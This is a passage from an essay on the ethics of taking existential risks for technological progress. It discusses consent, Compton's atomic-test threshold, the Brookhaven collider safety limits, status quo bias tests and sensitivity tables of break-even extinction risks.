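A risk is easier to justify when the people who bear it are the people who gain. In Bostrom's model of people now alive, everyone faces the danger and every survivor gets the longer life. In the standing example, the two groups overlap much less. If people live 80 years after success, about 125 trillion of them will benefit over the million years. The 500 million villagers who face immediate extinction would make up only 1 in 250,000 of the beneficiaries, even if all of them lived to see the success. People may choose to risk their own lives almost entirely for strangers, but it is much harder to justify making that choice for someone else.

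With slow progress, the people who start it would impose both the worst dangers and the greatest benefits on their descendants.

No method of deciding solves this completely. Requiring everyone to agree would let a single person block either the gamble or the decision to stay. A majority vote would leave out nearly everyone affected, because the living villagers are about 1 in 33,000 of the people who would ever live if the villages lasted a million years. The result could also depend on the voters' ages, since older people have more reason to hurry.

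A vote would still be better than leaving the choice to whoever controls the technology. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that giving a tiny minority privileged influence over humanity's fate is dangerous. They criticise the approach to existential risk that Bostrom founded. His definition of existential catastrophe includes both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion sustainable, equitable years without major technological progress, and Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find it wrong to put the two in the same class.

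Cremer and Kemp also present evidence that the values behind this approach are unusual. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that judges actions by their results. Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond human biology, and 90% of the 760 people who answered a 2007 survey of a leading transhumanist association were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they object to a small group relying on such a view to decide which risks everyone else will take. They want public deliberation as well as surveys.

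They are right about people alive today, who can at least answer when asked. But public approval cannot stand in for the consent of people who don't exist yet, and Jonas would say that even a unanimous vote gives nobody the right to end humanity. Neither of the two historical cases closest to such a decision involved anything close to a public vote.

### Three in a million

The *Wired* essay gives a figure of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. That figure goes back to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leading physicists. According to Buck, Compton had decided to call off the test if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower.

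Kent could not see how any calculation would give such a number. In the Los Alamos analysis, the physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered whether nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse fast enough to keep a reaction going, and whether one could spread through clouds of steam from the oceans. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect this. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way and recommended further work, but gave no estimate of the risk and no results from which anyone could derive one.

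In 2000, Kent asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the original work, about the estimate of three in a million. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had invented it "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck's article. Kent infers that Compton did give the estimate, and that he considered a real risk of about that size the highest acceptable for the sake of the wartime bomb.

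So the number is worthless as an estimate of the danger, but it is some evidence of the risk one responsible scientist thought he could accept on everyone's behalf. Jonas would not have accepted it, because he says that a leader may not use any means that could destroy humanity, even to save his nation. By that rule, the test was permissible only if the physicists could show that a catastrophe was not a serious possibility, and Bethe believed that they had. A small group made the decision in secret. By the time of the test, the war no longer strengthened the case for taking a risk, since Germany, whose possible bomb had prompted the American project, had surrendered two months earlier.

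### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999, newspapers reported fears that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, could destroy the Earth by smashing gold nuclei together at very high energy. In the scenario that received most attention, the collisions would produce a "killer strangelet," a hypothetical lump of unfamiliar matter that might turn ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the planet.

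This could happen only if stable strange matter exists, some of it can carry a negative charge, the collider can make it, it survives long enough to slow down, and it then fuses with ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Busza and colleagues cited the Moon's continued existence, and Dar and colleagues cited the fact that stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate.

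The groups used such evidence to calculate upper limits on the risk over the collider's planned ten years. Dar and colleagues' main limit was 1 in 50 million. Busza and colleagues' limits ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious their assumptions were.

Kent objected that the physicists had called these limits reassuring in themselves. He did not argue that the collider was dangerous. The true risk could be zero, and he left the theoretical arguments aside. With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means an expected 120 deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance means 60,000. He thought it clear that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. Alvaro de Rujula, a physicist involved in the safety work, told a magazine that it was "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's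 population.

Some of the reassurances were also mathematically wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. At their upper limit on the risk, 1 in 50 million per decade, the chance of destroying the Earth over that time would be about 63%. Busza and colleagues, in the first version of their paper, described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. After Kent criticized this description, they removed it and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

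The Moon's survival was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving until now if the risk had been as high as the limit. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent explained why physicists might misjudge such evidence. In ordinary research, scientists dismiss ideas that have a 1% chance of being right, but he wrote that even a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong is alarmingly high when an error could destroy the world.

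Kent proposed a stricter standard based on existing policy. British guidelines for nuclear waste required safety work to continue until the yearly risk of serious harm was below one in a million, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. If the limit shrinks in proportion to the number of deaths, it is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for an accident that would kill everyone on Earth. If the planet could support ten billion people for another billion years, extinction would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives, and counting them would lower the limit to 10⁻²².

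Officials at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and at Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test," under which a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent replied that one risk does not justify adding another that people could easily avoid, in this case by doing more theoretical work and running gentler experiments first. He also wanted society to agree on limits on risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and wanted people with no stake in the experiment to help apply them. At Brookhaven, the laboratory's leaders had chosen the experts.

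### From three in a million to one in three

These thresholds look inconsistent with the risks that Jones and Bostrom consider. Jones's one-in-three chance under log utility is more than 100,000 times Compton's limit. The table converts each risk into expected deaths, using Kent's population figure of 6 billion. It also shows how much extra life everyone would have to gain for the risk to be worth taking, assuming that people have 40 years left on average and that only those now alive count.

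| Source of the figure | Risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Extra life per person that would repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues' main limit | 1 in 50 million | 120 | 25 seconds |
| Compton's reported threshold | 3 in a million | 18,000 | 1 hour |
| Busza and colleagues' weakest limit | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | 3.5 hours |
| Jones, log utility | 33% | 2 billion | 20 years |
| Bostrom's simple test | 97% | 5.8 billion | 1,360 years |

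The same calculation can therefore support a strict limit on risk for a collider and a very high one for a technology that transforms everyone's life. The collider promised a better understanding of basic physics, which matters a great deal to some people but would not lengthen or enrich most lives. In Jones's model, survivors become 55 times richer, and in Bostrom's, they live another 1,400 years.

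Kent admits that leaving out benefits may make his limit too strict. Basic research occasionally leads to something that saves many lives, and the chance of that may be far larger than 10⁻¹⁵. If the collider had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a discovery that saved a billion people, it would save one life in expectation. That is far more than the six millionths of an expected death a year that his limit would allow, but it would not come close to justifying a risk as high as Dar and colleagues' limit of 120 expected deaths.

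A large enough benefit can outweigh the expected loss, but it doesn't remove the objection about consent. Some people may gladly give up the benefits to avoid the gamble. Overruling them at Compton's threshold would take about an hour of expected life from each of them, which is the kind of risk neighbors impose on one another all the time. At Jones's one in three, it would take about 13 years. Those who want the gamble may stand to gain even more than that, but the risk they impose on the people who refuse is no longer an ordinary one.

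## Checking the verdict for bias

People who refuse the gamble may have weighed it carefully, or they may just prefer the life they know. Psychologists call an unjustified preference for the way things are status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a study in which researchers offered California electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had much more reliable service than the others, about 60% chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58% chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the more reliable one. Unless each household's tastes matched the service it already had, many people were choosing what they were used to. A villager and a city dweller who each prefer their own level of technology may be doing the same.

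### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suggest that anyone who thinks raising some quantity would make things worse should ask whether lowering it would make things better. If not, the person should explain why the present level happens to be best, because very few levels can be better than all those around them. Someone who has no explanation is probably biased toward the status quo. Bostrom and Ord devised the test for proposals to raise human intelligence, but it also works for technology.

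Someone today who thinks more technology would do more harm than good passes the test if they would also like to return to the technology of 1900. If they wouldn't, they might say that the world already has vaccines and plentiful food, and that the next inventions are the ones that could kill everyone. That is a real reason, but they need evidence that the danger rises sharply just after the present. They might instead say that going back would starve billions, which is a good reason not to go back but doesn't show that more technology would be bad.

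A villager who opposes progress should likewise say whether the villages ought to give up farming and live by foraging. A villager who says no because foraging would feed only about 8 million people, instead of 500 million, is treating a larger population as better. On the total view, that reasoning favors progress unless its risk is above 99%. The villager has a better answer if farming could not cause extinction but some later invention could. Bostrom and Ord accept risk as a possible answer, provided that people also consider the chance of unexpectedly good results.

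They admit that the test is less decisive for very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain the best one. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that it is useful in fewer cases than they claim. The step from village life to a mature technological civilization is a very large change, so the test is less useful here than for judging a new well or medicine.

### The double reversal test

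Bostrom and Ord also have a version for people who say that change is too disruptive or risky. They imagine a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to make up for it. Most people would use the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. If the higher intelligence is worth keeping, they argue, the therapy would have been worth using even without the poison.

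The villagers' version might begin with a blight that halves their harvests. They breed better crops and return to their old standard of living. When the blight ends, they would be foolish to destroy the new seeds, so they had good reason to breed them even without the blight. If they had instead fought a plague by learning to engineer viruses, they might sensibly want to destroy that knowledge once the plague ended. A person today could ask the same about an AI built to replace failing antibiotics. If they would want to shut it down once the antibiotics worked again, because it might still kill everyone, they are worried about the danger and not just attached to the present.

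However, this version is unfair to people who fear transition risk. Bostrom and Ord say it already takes risk into account, but by the time anyone decides whether to keep the technology, the danger of developing it is over. Villagers who have survived a 20% risk of extinction should usually keep what they gained, but that doesn't show they were right to take the risk.

A better check for a one-off danger is to swap the starting points. Suppose people with a welfare of 5 are about to fall permanently to village life, with a welfare of 1, and the only way to prevent it might kill everyone. Villagers should accept as much risk to rise from 1 to 5 as these people would accept to avoid the fall, because both groups are choosing between the same futures. If population doesn't count, the break-even risk is 80% for both. Someone who would risk 30% to keep modern hospitals, but would let villagers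 risk only 1% to get them, is treating a loss as worse than an equally large missed gain. Jonas makes a similar distinction in his exception for a nation at war. The check can also favor caution, since anyone who wouldn't accept even a 5% risk to avoid village life shouldn't recommend an 80% risk to the villagers.

### What deserves keeping

The best reply to these tests comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argues in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) for a bias toward keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed it and used the same stone to carve an even better statue of Eve. Cohen would keep the *David*, because someone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the world fails to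 value the statue itself. People may also value a thing, such as a wedding dress, because of its place in their own lives.

If Cohen is right, a person can oppose change in both directions without being irrational. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, calls this a "partial" defense against the reversal test, since the reason to keep what exists may be weaker than the reasons for change. Cohen's view also allows both the villager and the city dweller to prefer their own way of life, because each would lose something different by switching.

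Cohen's argument supports preserving the villagers' languages, songs, crafts, festivals and the ties between families who have farmed the same valley for centuries. It doesn't support preserving hunger or the deaths of children, which are not valuable. Cohen also thought that justice always outweighs the bias, so the bias could not justify keeping serfdom in a village. He wanted valuable things to remain what they are, but he accepted that they could change in some ways. Pugh and colleagues point out that All Souls, his old Oxford college, is still All Souls after getting plumbing and electricity. By the same reasoning, the villages could have clean water and vaccines and still be the same villages.

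Cohen's argument is harder to answer if success would change human beings themselves. He would not want genetic engineering to remove all bad human traits, such as envy, partly because those traits belong to the creatures we cherish. But a city dweller today has the same human nature as a villager, so this is a reason to reject some kinds of success, not to stay at low technology.

Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, puts the bias into a formula. A thing worth x should give way to one worth y only if

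y − x > Δ(x),

where Δ(x) is the extra weight x gets for already existing. Adding this weight to the value of the low-technology state changes the break-even risk to 1 − (L + Δ)/H. If Δ is half of L, the risk falls only from 99% to 98.5% on the total view, and from 80% to 70% for someone who ignores population. With the satisfaction surveys as well, it falls from 32% to nothing, and even a perfectly safe success would not be worth the loss of village life.

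Bader objects that the replacement gets the same protection once it exists, so although the villagers would be right to mourn their old life, their descendants would also be right to refuse to go back to it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the bias on people's attachments, which fade gradually after a loss. If they fade within a century, Δ is half the value of a century of village life, or 0.005% of L, and it barely affects the result. Cohen thought that a valuable thing deserves keeping whether or not anyone is attached to it, so his view could support a much larger Δ, but nobody has a way to measure it.

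### Whether foragers were right to farm

Another way to check a verdict is to apply it to a choice people have already made. Diamond (1987), in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, argues that farming made most lives worse. Skeletons from Greece and Turkey show that men's average height fell from 5 feet 9 inches near the end of the ice ages to 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC. Archaeologists also excavated about 800 skeletons at Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize farming around AD 1150. After the change, signs of anemia became four times as common and signs of infection three times as common, while estimated life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19. Diamond blames a poorer diet, dependence on a few crops and crowded settlements where disease could spread.

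The fall in life expectancy may be partly an illusion. Farming women had more children, and a growing population has more child deaths for each adult death even if the risk of dying at each age stays the same. Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?*, a reply to Diamond, also casts doubt on the claim that foragers suffered less murder or enslavement than farmers. Still, the drop in height and the signs of disease are good evidence that early farmers were less healthy.

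Suppose a year of life was worth 1.5 units of welfare to a forager and 1 to a farmer, and is worth 3.5 today. A world of 500 million farmers then has about 40 times as much total welfare as a world of 8 million foragers, so on the total view farming was an improvement even before industry. For someone who ignores population, 10,000 years of farming lost 5,000 units compared with foraging, and modern life gains 2 units a year. It would take 2,500 years to make up the loss, and only about 200 have passed. Whether farming was a mistake therefore depends partly on how long modern civilization lasts, and at the Stern Review's hazard rate it would probably not last long enough to make up the loss.

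Foragers could not have known any of this. Bostrom and Ord similarly argue that a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, deciding whether to become as intelligent as modern people could not have foreseen literature, music or science. Unforeseen benefits are a reason not to judge progress only by its predictable results, but progress also brings harms that foragers could not have foreseen, such as nuclear weapons.

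The spread of farming does not show that people preferred it. In Diamond's account, growing bands took up farming to feed more people and briefly had plenty of food, until their populations grew to match the supply. They then outnumbered the remaining foragers and drove them off or killed them. This supports Jonas's warning that people may lose their freedom to choose after the first step. But farming did not threaten extinction, so the example is more relevant to progress that makes life worse than to progress that ends it.

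### Gambles that nobody survives

People often defend a new technology by pointing out that past ones turned out well. This is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a gamble that had killed everyone. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this problem the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. Suppose a disaster had a 50% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 10% chance of leaving survivors. Only about 9% of possible histories with survivors would include the disaster, so survivors who estimated its probability from their own past would think it far less likely than it was.

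Philosophers disagree about whether people can treat their own survival as ordinary evidence. Even if they can, survival is weak evidence about moderate risks. Suppose a past invention was equally likely to have carried a 1% or a 20% risk of extinction. After surviving it, people should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to only about 55%. Surviving five inventions with the same risk would raise it to 74%. In practice, inventions differ so much that surviving the steam engine is almost no evidence about the danger of engineered viruses. Humanity's 200,000-year survival is better evidence about natural dangers because those have changed much less.

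Near misses and smaller disasters are more informative than disasters that leave no survivors, because people are left to study them. A society that wants to learn from its past should count its near misses and smaller disasters as well as its successes.

### Comparing real villages with an ideal future

Bias can also favor progress. In January 2024, H.F. asked on the EA Forum, *Why can't we accept the human condition as it existed in 2010?* The post describes a world in which humans stay in charge for more than 10,000 years, nobody builds AI as capable as people, and people live at most about a century. One commenter replied that such a world would not be terrible, apart from the suffering of animals, but one transformed by technology would be much better. H.F. answered that people who favor technology seem to expect a utopia, and saw no reason to believe that AI would bring one.

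H.F.'s world keeps nuclear weapons, so it is not a low-technology state. Another commenter asked how many nuclear wars it could survive. H.F. thought some people would survive each war, and would rather civilization were certain to collapse than accept a risk of extinction above 5%. H.F. later decided that permanently halting technology wasn't realistic.

The complaint about utopia is fair to make of the running example, in which avoiding catastrophe guarantees a million excellent years. Suppose instead that avoiding catastrophe gives a 10% chance of that future and a 90% chance of 1,000 years in which 10 billion people have a welfare of 2. The break-even risk then falls from 99% to 90% on the total view. Someone who ignores population but adds up the years should refuse the gamble even with no immediate risk, unless the chance of the excellent future is above about 20%.

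A million years of stable village life is an ideal, since a ban on progress would have to be extraordinarily reliable to last that long. Comparing that ideal with the average of all the ways progress might go is just as biased as comparing real villages with a utopia.

### Halving and doubling the inputs

The last check is whether a modest mistake in one number would reverse the verdict. The table shows how the break-even risk changes if the estimated value of either future is off by a factor of two.

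| Case | Original break-even risk | L doubled or H halved | L halved or H doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 99% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Total view, success lasts 20,000 years | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Ignoring population | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Ignoring population, using the surveys | 32% | none: worse than L even if success is certain | 66% |

Suppose the actual risk is 20%, and the only alternative is to stay in the villages forever. On the total view, if success lasts a long time, changing any one estimate by a factor of two doesn't affect the decision, nor does doubling the risk to 40%. Even if the population, welfare and duration of both futures were all changed by a factor of two in the villages' favor, the break-even risk would still be 36%.

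If success lasts 20,000 years, halving its population, welfare or duration reverses the decision, as does doubling any of the three for the villages. With the survey figures, halving the welfare of success or doubling the actual risk is enough to reverse it. The risk Jones would accept also falls sharply when γ, the curvature of utility, doubles from 1 to 2.

It is also generous to assume that anyone knows these numbers to within a factor of two. Clancy's two groups of forecasters disagreed by far more than that about the yearly risk of extinction, enough to change how long success would last and so reverse the decision. If the society can wait, doubling the chance that a pause becomes permanent can also reverse the decision.
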